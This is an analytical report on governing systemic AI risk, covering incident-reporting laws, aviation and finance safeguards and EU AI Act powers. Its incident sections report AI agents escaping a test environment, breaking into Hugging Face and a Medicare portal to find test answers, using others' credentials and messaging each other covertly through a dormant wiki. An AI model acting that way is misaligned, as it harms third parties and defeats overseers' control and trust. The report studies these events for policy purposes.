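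In 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework, with 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory for anyone who adopts it. If countries use the same fields, they can merge their records and spot duplicates more easily. But the framework is voluntary and doesn't give anyone an incentive to report incidents.

### Duties to report

As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had made incident reports compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Several American states have since done the same.

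| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the gravest disruptions | Requires a link to one provider's system |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Unclear for models still in testing and for misbehaviour that does no damage |
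| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models, to the state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Narrow definition of an incident |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Developers of the most advanced models | 72 hours | Essentially California's definition |

High-risk systems under the AI Act include credit scoring and software that sorts CVs, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Article 72 requires their providers to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Where relevant, providers must also analyse how a system interacts with other AI systems. This requirement comes closest of these rules to addressing systemic risk, but it gives providers no right to inspect their competitors' products.

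Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers the reporting of serious incidents. These include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the reporting period starts once a provider knows of a possible incident and finds that its own system caused it, or probably did.

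The ten lenders that share a model would probably have nothing to report, because no single rejection would meet this definition unless the model discriminated unlawfully.

These duties have also hardly begun. After this year's amendments, the rules for high-risk systems apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to a Chinese-language article by Gao (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, although the deadline was August 2025.

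California's definition covers deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic" risk, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. Models that deceive their developers are covered too if the deception materially raises such a risk. AI agents broke into outside systems several times in 2026, but Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, conclude that none of these cases clearly met the threshold in the state laws.

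The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill from July 2026, has a similar gap. Its sponsors cite the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened during a test, as a reason for the bill. But the bill would require reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out.

### Usage studies and records of agents

Developers have the best data on how people use their systems, and they publish some of it. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by OpenAI staff and the economist David Deming, used software to classify messages from more than a million conversations without any person reading them. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, and roughly 70% of their messages were unrelated to work.

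The study covered only consumer accounts, leaving out businesses and the many products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, where a shared fault could spread most widely. OpenAI also chose the categories. The benefits office would have had no warning from a study with a category for "writing", because it needed to know how many people were writing appeals.

Privacy protections can also make monitoring less effective. Anthropic's monitoring tool, Clio, sorts conversations into groups and discards any group with too few users. This makes it harder to identify a person from the results, but it can hide a rare and dangerous use. A developer can search for such uses separately, but only if it already knows what to look for.

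Agents need other records because they act on systems whose owners never agreed to deal with them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers, which would let the recipient of a request see which agent sent it and who is responsible, and activity logs, which would record what the agent did. If thousands of automated requests slowed down a shop's website, its owner could see whether one company's agents were sending them and ask that company to stop.

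Self-labeling works for agents that stay within their limits. The OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face used other people's credentials, and an agent that does that is unlikely to label itself honestly. A label that the developer's network added to all outgoing traffic would be harder to avoid. Logs were more useful in that case because OpenAI could use them to reconstruct what its agents had done, but outsiders could see only what OpenAI chose to share.

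### How news of the Hugging Face intrusion travelled

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates.

| Date | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission |
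| July 5 | OpenAI's security staff responded to an outage the agents had caused, without grasping the wider problem |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had stopped an attack by an AI agent, whose owner it could not identify |
| July 19–20 | An alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected its own agents to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public |

The first delay was inside OpenAI, where one team had seen warning signs about six weeks before the July outage, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the agents' messages or what they meant. The agents were also more dangerous together because those working on separate tests passed on what they had found, so a reviewer who looked at a single run might have seen only one odd note.

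Hugging Face found the intrusion independently. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company had reported it to law enforcement before anyone knew the source, so police first heard about it from the victim.

Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a corporate blog post. But on July 31 Commission officials said that OpenAI had told them before going public, and that Anthropic had done the same for intrusions by its own models, as Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

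Both accounts can be true. A notice to the Commission does not automatically reach Parliament, and the officials did not say how far ahead they had heard. A message on the morning of July 21 would fit their account but leave them no time to warn anyone. Benifei's complaint is weak evidence that OpenAI failed to inform the Commission, but it shows that one of the law's negotiators had no better source than the public did.

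The early notice was also incomplete. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and asked for more, according to *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies by late August.

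Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks OpenAI probably did not, because the EU AI Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider this case reportable but warn that future ones may not be. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, but an internal prototype did most of the damage. If the prototype had acted alone, the case for a duty to report would have been weaker.

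Nobody had a clear duty to report what the OpenAI team saw in May, when a report could have done the most good. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen days for other serious harm. But as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out, no deadline applies when a model misbehaves without measurable consequences.

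The wiki in that headline is another such case. OpenAI's agents used the dormant German site to pass messages, making about 18,000 posts over two months until outside researchers found the activity. The Next Web reports that the Commission confirmed receiving an incident report, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says OpenAI never filed one. Without a public register of reports, outsiders cannot check which account is right.

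Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Article 73 already allows a provider to send an incomplete first report and fill in the rest later. A similar rule for near misses would have suited both this case and the signs in May.

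### False alarms and supervisors' own AI

Earlier notice would also mean more false alarms. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day, and ten of them are dangerous. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one safe session in 1,000 will produce about 1,000 false alarms a day. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 31 people working full time. A higher threshold for flagging sessions might reduce the false alarms to ten a day but catch only five of the dangerous sessions.

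Küsters makes the same objection to relying on monitors that read a model's written reasoning, because finding a problem in one session is much easier than raising useful alarms across millions of sessions. OpenAI's review of its records is not a fair test of what it could have caught at the time, because it had used hindsight to improve its monitor.

Regulators have fewer people for this work than the companies do. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began in August 2026. If every developer reported every oddity, the unit could easily miss the important ones. A short form for near misses would help if staff only had to sort the forms and look for patterns.

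Supervisors can automate some of the sorting. Davis (2026) reports in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that financial regulators already use AI to monitor exposures and communications. Market supervisors are well placed to do this because they can compare firms. For example, software could flag rivals that stop selling the same goods, and staff could then investigate why.

Kim and colleagues found that language models often make the same mistakes, so a supervisor whose monitoring software uses the same model as the firms may miss the same problems they do. Traders can also learn which patterns raise an alarm and avoid them. A supervisor can guard against both problems by having staff examine a random sample of the cases that the software cleared. If they find two bad cases in 1,000, then roughly one in every 500 cleared cases is bad, which checking only the alarms would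 not reveal.

### What aviation has that AI lacks

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The US aviation regulator set up a reporting system in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish them, has run the system since 1976. It removes names before sharing reports, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

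| What helps in aviation | The position in AI |
|---|---|
| A neutral body receives reports of near misses | Compulsory reports go to public authorities, and the EU's can also impose fines |
| People who report honest mistakes get protection | The EU has a confidential channel for whistleblowers, but companies have no comparable protection |
| Authorities know how many flights take place | Developers hold the usage figures and publish some of them |
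| Public investigators can take the flight recorders | OpenAI invited the outside researchers who studied its agents |
| A regulator can order a repair to every aircraft of one type | A developer can update a hosted model for everyone, but not the copies that people have downloaded |

AI developers can often repair a fault for all their users within hours, an advantage over aviation. An AI system's records can also be more detailed than a flight recorder's, but it is difficult to get them to someone outside the company. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance notes in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that almost everything the public knows about the intrusion comes from the company responsible for it.

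Companies have good reasons to say little about incidents. A report can lead to lawsuits and fines, reveal trade secrets or show attackers an unfixed weakness. The Commission's reporting form states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This gives companies some reassurance, but much less than pilots get when they report incidents.

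A neutral body for AI could keep company names confidential while publishing patterns in the incidents, and the law could reduce penalties for a near miss that a company reported promptly. The company would still have to pay for any damage it caused, because otherwise it might find it cheaper to keep reporting the same fault than to repair it.

But confidential reports would not produce reliable incident rates. NASA warns that its reports are voluntary and cannot be used to measure how common a problem is. Pilots also have a personal incentive to report hazards, because a crash could kill them, and software companies mostly lack that incentive.

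Aviation's methods work much better for an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face than for a backlog of appeals. A near miss has a time, a place and usually a witness. When appeals take longer every month, the people waiting may not know that an AI assistant is involved, and nobody who used one did anything wrong. To detect this kind of harm, an official would have to track waiting times at a sample of offices from before the assistants were released, and ask each developer how many appeals its product was helping people write.

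## Stress tests, circuit breakers and supplier oversight in finance

Monitoring can show that risks are building, but it prevents harm only if someone acts on the findings. Financial authorities have long experience of both monitoring and intervening. After the 2008 crisis they expanded macroprudential regulation, which aims to keep the whole financial system stable rather than each firm. Any benefit that governance adds to good design should therefore be clearest in finance.

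Suppose ten banks each have assets of 100, funded by 92 of borrowed money and 8 of their own capital. Each must keep capital of at least 7% of its assets. Half of every bank's assets are the same kind of bond, whose price falls by 1% for every 20 that banks sell. Bad loans now cost each bank 2. Its capital drops to 6, or 6.1% of its remaining assets, so it must sell 12.3 of bonds and use the money to repay debt to get back to 7%.

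| After the first sale | One bank sells | All ten sell |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the bond's price | 0.6% | 6.1% |
| Loss on the bonds each seller keeps | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Each seller's capital ratio | 6.7% | 4.4% |

A supervisor looking at one bank would approve of the sale, and a few smaller sales would bring that bank back into compliance. But when all ten banks sell, the falling price costs each of them more than the bad loans did. After a second round of sales, they have almost no bonds left and still break the rule.

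The remedy is to relax the capital requirement when banks look weak. If the supervisor lowers it to 6%, no bank has to sell anything. This is safe only if banks have already built up enough capital, so authorities add a buffer in normal times that they can release in bad ones. In its *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026), the Bank of England kept the UK's buffer at 2%.

In September 2022, British government bond prices fell, and many pension funds that had borrowed against the bonds had to sell them to raise cash, which pushed prices lower still. The Bank of England bought 19.3 billion pounds of bonds to stop the spiral, and regulators then made the funds hold larger reserves. During the war with Iran in 2026, selling by hedge funds again amplified price swings, but the market kept working. The Bank of England partly credits the larger reserves. It helped make the reforms it is judging,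 but the funds did go through a real shock.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

The flash crash is the best-documented case of automated traders together destabilising a market. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

1. By 2:30 p.m., worries about European debt had already pushed prices down. Standing orders to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly 6 billion dollars to 2.65 billion.
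2. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
3. High-frequency traders, whose software holds positions very briefly, bought many of the first contracts. At about 2:41 they began selling them, largely to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.
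4. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which carried the fall into the stock market. Orders to buy the E-Mini fell to 58 million dollars.
5. At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover.
6. Many individual shares kept falling because firms had paused their own trading software. Some sell orders met only placeholder bids of a cent. By 3:00 most prices were back to normal, and exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices.

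The fund's program did what its owner had asked, selling 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. But if each contract it sold led traders to exchange more than about 11 contracts in the next minute, its sales would keep accelerating. The same company had used a better design for an earlier sale of similar size, combining manual trading with software that also considered price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell that way, compared with about 20 minutes on May 6.

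The fund's share of the blame is still disputed. The Chicago exchange objected that the fund's orders made up less than 9% of trading while it was selling. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his home in London, with placing large fake orders that day, and he later pleaded guilty to spoofing. The 2010 report does not mention him. Even with complete trading records, investigators took five years to identify one possible contributor.

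### How circuit breakers work

A circuit breaker stops trading when a price moves by more than a set amount. US exchanges introduced market-wide breakers after the crash of October 1987. They did not trip in the 2010 flash crash, because the Dow Jones index fell about 9% and the first threshold was then 10%. Regulators later lowered the thresholds and added limits for individual shares.

| US rule | Trigger | What stops | How long |
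|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous close | All share trading | 15 minutes, but no halt from 3:25 p.m. |
| Market-wide, level 2 | A fall of 13% | All share trading | The same |
| Market-wide, level 3 | A fall of 20% | All share trading | The rest of the day |
| Limit up–limit down | A share reaches a band around its average price over five minutes, usually 5% for large companies and 10% for others | Trades outside the band, then all trading in the share if it stays at the limit for 15 seconds | At least 5 minutes |

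A trading pause gives people time to find out what is happening and buyers time to return. It can stop a fall caused by a shortage of buy orders, as on May 6, but it cannot undo losses on bad loans.

The market-wide circuit breaker tripped four times in March 2020 as investors reacted to the pandemic. Each time, the index had fallen 7%, and trading stopped for 15 minutes. On March 16, the index kept falling after the halt and closed down 12%, but it never reached the second threshold. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market as intended. However, its members had an interest in the system they were reviewing, and nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

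Critics worry about a magnet effect, in which traders who see a halt coming rush to sell before it starts. The usual example is China, which on January 4, 2016 introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index had moved 5%, and for the rest of the day at 7%. The market hit both thresholds that day. On January 7 it closed for the day less than half an hour after opening, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

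After the first halt in China, a further fall of two percentage points would stop trading until the next day. In the US, the next threshold is six points away and triggers another short pause. The Chinese case is strong evidence against setting thresholds close together, but weaker evidence against breakers in general. The breaker was not the only cause of the selling, since the index fell by about 5% on January 11, when the breaker was not in force.

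On August 24, 2015, US share prices opened sharply lower after a fall in China. The market-wide breaker did not trip, but the limits on individual securities caused 1,278 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares, and its price normally stays close to the basket's value because traders buy the fund when it is cheaper than the basket and sell the shares. Many shares had not opened or were halted that morning, so traders could not value the baskets or sell shares to protect themselves. They withdrew, and the funds' prices dropped, which caused more halts. At its low, one large fund that tracks the S&P 500 was down 26%, while the index was down only about 5%.

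Each halt was reasonable for the security it covered, but together the halts cut the links that normally hold the funds' prices in place. Shutting down one AI agent could do similar damage if other agents rely on its output, so anyone planning a shutdown needs to know what depends on that agent.

### Testing banks before a crisis

Supervisors use stress tests to find weaknesses in banks before a crisis, whereas circuit breakers are triggered after prices fall. A supervisor describes a severe recession or market crash, and banks calculate how much they would lose in it. A bank that would end up with too little capital may have to raise more or pay smaller dividends.

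In May 2009 US supervisors tested the 19 largest bank groups and told ten of them to raise about 75 billion dollars between them. The results were published, so investors could see which banks were short of capital and by how much. A European test in July 2011 gave the Belgian-French bank Dexia a comfortable pass, but governments had to rescue it three months later. The test measured losses, but Dexia could no longer get the short-term loans it depended on.

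Testing banks separately can also miss the spiral in the bond example, because the spiral depends on how each bank responds to the others' sales. The Bank of England therefore runs a system-wide exercise with several rounds. Firms say what they would do in a crisis, learn the combined effect of everyone's actions, and answer again. The Bank is now running a second exercise on riskier credit markets, including private credit, where investment funds lend directly to companies.

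This is close to what a tester of pricing agents would need, and finance has two advantages. Supervisors can require regulated firms to provide data, and they can add up banks' losses because all are measured in money. Private credit is a harder case because much of the lending takes place outside banks. Tighter bank rules may have encouraged this shift. If so, governance moved some of the risk to places where supervisors see less of it.

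### Supervising technology suppliers

A bank with plenty of capital can still stop working if its software supplier fails. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. The FSB's *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world* describes a Google Cloud failure in London that affected card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at the financial app Revolut. It also affected services at several other institutions.

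A single bank has little power over a supplier of that size. The EU and the UK have therefore given financial authorities some direct powers over the most important suppliers.

| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2025 | January 2025 |
| Main information | Registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts | Data from firms, and tests and incident reports from designated suppliers |
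| Who chooses the suppliers | The three European supervisory authorities | The Treasury |
| What authorities can do | Inspect suppliers, fine those that withhold information and recommend changes | Make binding rules, give directions and restrict a supplier's services to financial firms |
| Main gap | A supplier may decline a recommendation if it explains why | The powers apply only to suppliers that the Treasury has designated |

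If a supplier ignores a serious problem, EU countries' supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks suspend or stop using that supplier. This power is hard to use because moving a bank to another cloud provider takes a long time, and the bank would suffer before the supplier did. The UK's formal powers are stronger. But Parliament's Treasury Committee complained in January 2026 that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and in July the Bank of England was still stressing the need to put the regime into operation.

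The EU published its first list of 19 critical suppliers in November 2025. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no company whose main product is an AI model. Supervisors can partly oversee such models through the cloud companies that host them.

Neither regime addresses the risk from suppliers that work properly. If 50 investment funds use the same reliable model and it recommends that they all sell, the supplier has no outage to report. Better oversight might lead more funds to choose that supplier, which would increase the monoculture.

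### What authorities said about AI in 2026

The most urgent warnings in 2026 concerned cyberattacks. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which oversees the EU's financial system as a whole, raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) describes how AI can leave banks less time to repair their software safely. Software makers usually get about 90 days to repair a newly discovered weakness before its finder publishes it. The most advanced AI models find more weaknesses than human experts and can turn one into a working attack in minutes or hours, which once took experts days or weeks. Banks that receive many urgent repairs at once must either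 install them with less testing and risk an outage, or test them properly and stay exposed for longer. The ESRB expects AI to help defenders too, but mostly later. Its general warning does not oblige banks or AI companies to act.

In late August Andrew Bailey wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities. He warned that advanced AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence across the financial system (FSB, 2026). He also called for preparation for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Firms should be able to rebuild important systems from "bare metal", meaning empty machines.

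*Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), a European Central Bank (ECB) study released in November, examined how banks and asset managers use AI. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that firms can share a risk even when they use AI for different tasks, because they depend on the same few model and cloud companies. If one of those companies failed, a bank's fraud checks and a fund's research could stop on the same day. The study calls for better data on AI use, stronger oversight of critical suppliers, and changes to market safeguards.

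The authorities agree, but their statements are not independent evidence. Bailey is also governor of the Bank of England, and Christine Lagarde heads both the ECB and the ESRB. Their statements about cyberattacks rest on tests of what current models can do, while those about AI in trading are mostly about the future. In a speech covered by The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026), Lagarde said that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks already use generative AI, but mostly in ways that give it little autonomy.

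In *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, argued that AI trading agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they respond alike to the same trigger. She asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Another possibility is a design fix that builds public policy aims into the agents' own objectives.

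Existing circuit breakers cover part of this risk. They respond to prices, so they work the same way whether people or AI agents are selling. Nobody has to prove that a model is faulty, which matters because the agents might all be reacting sensibly to the same news. A switch that stopped only AI agents would need reliable labels on their orders, and it could remove buyers as well as sellers. The larger gap is in markets without a central exchange, such as much of the bond market, where no single operator can pause all trading.

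Whether agents herd also depends on how they work. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated two types of agent. Q-learning programs, like those in the early pricing studies, coordinated well but were prone to something like a bank run. Language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour was varied and unpredictable. A rule designed for one type might therefore work badly for the other.

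The Bank of England is testing this with its own simulations, together with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. In April it rejected the Treasury Committee's charge of "wait and see" in a letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). The simulations support the Bank's case, but they have not yet produced a binding rule. The committee's complaint about supplier designations was also mainly a matter for the Treasury, which the Bank cannot overrule.

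### The investment boom is a different risk

The same authorities also worry that investors have paid too much for AI companies, a danger that does not depend on how banks use AI. The companies' shares could crash if AI turned out to be much less useful than investors expect, but AI-assisted trading and cyberattacks would then be less dangerous. If AI became extremely capable, those dangers would grow, and the shares might turn out to be underpriced.

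According to the Bank of England, the S&P 500 accounts for around half the value of the world's shares, and AI companies for around half of the S&P 500, up from a quarter in 2022. AI companies therefore make up roughly a quarter of global share value. They are also borrowing more, sometimes through separate entities that keep the debt off their own balance sheets. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) adds that circular financing makes real demand hard to judge. Typically, a technology company invests in an AI company, which spends the money on the investor's products.

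Stress tests suit this risk fairly well because supervisors can express it in money. In a scenario from Bank of England staff, a 45% fall in US share prices over six quarters lowered UK output by 2.2 percentage points. UK banks had already come through tests at least that severe. The Bank concluded that a fall in shares alone would be unlikely to threaten UK financial stability directly, but that borrowed money and many investors holding similar positions could make it worse. Government bond markets kept working in the scenario, and the damage could have been much greater if they had not.

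Circuit breakers would not help against a slow decline. A 45% fall spread evenly over six quarters is about 0.16% a day, which would not trip any threshold.

The two kinds of risk could still interact. Bad news about AI profits might lead similar trading agents to sell at the same time, or cause a cash shortage at a supplier that many banks rely on. A supervisor would need capital buffers for the sell-off and a tested replacement for the supplier.

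### Which conditions exist outside finance

Stress tests, circuit breakers and supplier oversight depend on measurable exposures, a supervisor with data from every firm, and the power to stop or change what firms do.

| Setting | What someone could measure | Who sees the whole | Who can halt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US share trading | Prices and orders | Exchanges and regulators | Exchanges, within seconds |
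| Data centres on a power grid | Megawatts | The grid operator, except for the centres' internal controls | The operator, by ordering cuts in supply |
| Sellers' software on one marketplace | Prices and sales | The marketplace | The marketplace |
| Crop advice from many vendors | Area recommended for each crop | Nobody before planting | Nobody |
| AI agents on the open internet | No agreed unit | Nobody | Each developer, for the models it hosts |

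An online marketplace is the closest equivalent to a stock exchange. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers asking extremely high prices for a textbook about flies. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the second seller's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, so both prices rose by about 27% a day. The more expensive copy reached 23.7 million dollars. A rule that froze any listing whose price doubled within a week would have stopped the increase on the third day. Amazon had the data and the power to apply such a rule without any new law.

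An agriculture ministry could collect the planned recommendations of crop-advice vendors before each season and publish the totals. This would give the onion programs the information they lack, but the ministry would need a rule requiring vendors to report and a way to check their figures.

The first condition is hardest to meet for general-purpose AI. A bank can state its exposure to a borrower in euros, but a hospital has no similar figure for its dependence on a language model. Hospitals could start with a register of suppliers, as EU banks have, and record how many hours each service could continue without them. The register would be useful but incomplete. The ESRB notes that even a single financial institution has difficulty tracking where it uses AI, because AI is built into customer interfaces, internal agents and outside services.

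The power to halt a system is useful only if stopping it does less harm than letting it run. When a stock exchange pauses for 15 minutes, investors still own the same shares. But a hospital that loses its scheduling software has patients waiting, and the farmer whose planter had no manual switch could not plant. Breeden asks whether banks should be able to take over one another's basic functions in an emergency, as under a Ukrainian programme that began in 2022. Other services that depend on AI would need similar arrangements, and regular practice in using them, before a regulator could safely order a shutdown.

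## How the law treats systemic risk from AI

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power under the EU's AI Act to inspect certain AI models, order changes to them and fine their developers, much as a bank supervisor can with banks. The Act has a special category for models that pose systemic risk. The United States relies on state laws and voluntary promises, and several federal bills are under discussion.

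### Which models the EU's rules cover

The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text with this year's amendments, gives two ways for a general-purpose model to enter the category.

The first is a computing threshold. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of text. A model with 100 billion parameters would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of such a model has to notify the Commission, even if it plans to release the model as open source. The developer can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk, as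 Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

The second is designation, by which the Commission can add a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. *Annex 13*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the criteria, which include the size of the model and its training data, and the model's reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

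Computation is easy to count but is only a rough guide to danger. A better training method can produce a stronger model with fewer operations, so Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary. Computation also has little to do with how many people depend on a model. The credit model that ten lenders share would take a tiny fraction of 10²⁵ operations to train.

The reach criterion is closer to the concerns of people who study monoculture. Hacker and colleagues object that an older model may leave the category when a stronger one appears. The reach criterion partly answers this objection, because the Commission could designate the older model for its thousands of business users. But the Act still defines systemic risk by the most advanced capabilities, so a developer could challenge a designation based on reach alone. No court has yet decided such a case.

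### What the developer must do

Article 55 gives the developers of these models four extra duties, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*:

- test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attacks on it
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, sale or use
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules
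- protect the model and the machines that hold it against attack.

The Article does not specify how much testing is enough. For that, developers can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta has not signed and must show the Commission that it complies another way.

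The Code names four risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
2. loss of control over a model
3. cyberattacks
4. harmful manipulation of people.

A signatory decides in advance how much of each risk it would accept, tests the model against those limits, and sends the AI Office a report before release. It must also look for other systemic risks. An appendix lists suggested areas, including critical infrastructure, economic security, democratic processes and concentrated power. It also lists cascading effects as a feature of systemic risk and interactions with other AI models as a source.

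The Code therefore covers more than its four headline risks, but those four are the only ones a signatory must always assess. Whether it assesses others depends on which risks it identifies itself. If it concludes that interactions with rival models are not a serious concern, it does not have to assess them further unless the AI Office objects.

### What the Commission can do

| Power | What it allows | Main condition |
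|---|---|---|
| Request information | Demand documents and answers | The Commission must state its legal basis and purpose |
| Evaluate a model | Test it, directly or through independent experts | The documents were not enough, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
| Require changes | Order compliance or risk reduction, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
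| Fine the developer | Up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently, and can first respond to the findings |

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the ceiling on fines. For any company with annual sales above 500 million euros, the ceiling is 3% of those sales, so a company with sales of 20 billion could be fined 600 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that refusing to answer a request is itself grounds for a fine.

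A regulation that took effect on August 10, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), strengthens the Commission's power to evaluate models. The Commission can ask for a model's source code and weights (the numbers that training produces), and can inspect and alter the system's state during a test. It can require a developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which makes it harder to prepare a model for the test. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market on the basis of a provisional finding, before opening formal proceedings.

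These powers go well beyond reading a company's own safety report. They depend on staff, though, and the AI Office has few. Soares counts 145 people, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. That would bring the two teams to 110. The research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

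Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, argued in July that the Office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. This makes sense for dangers that one model can cause, but it is a poor way to find harms that arise among many ordinary products. Finding those harms would require people who watch whole markets.

### The first cases

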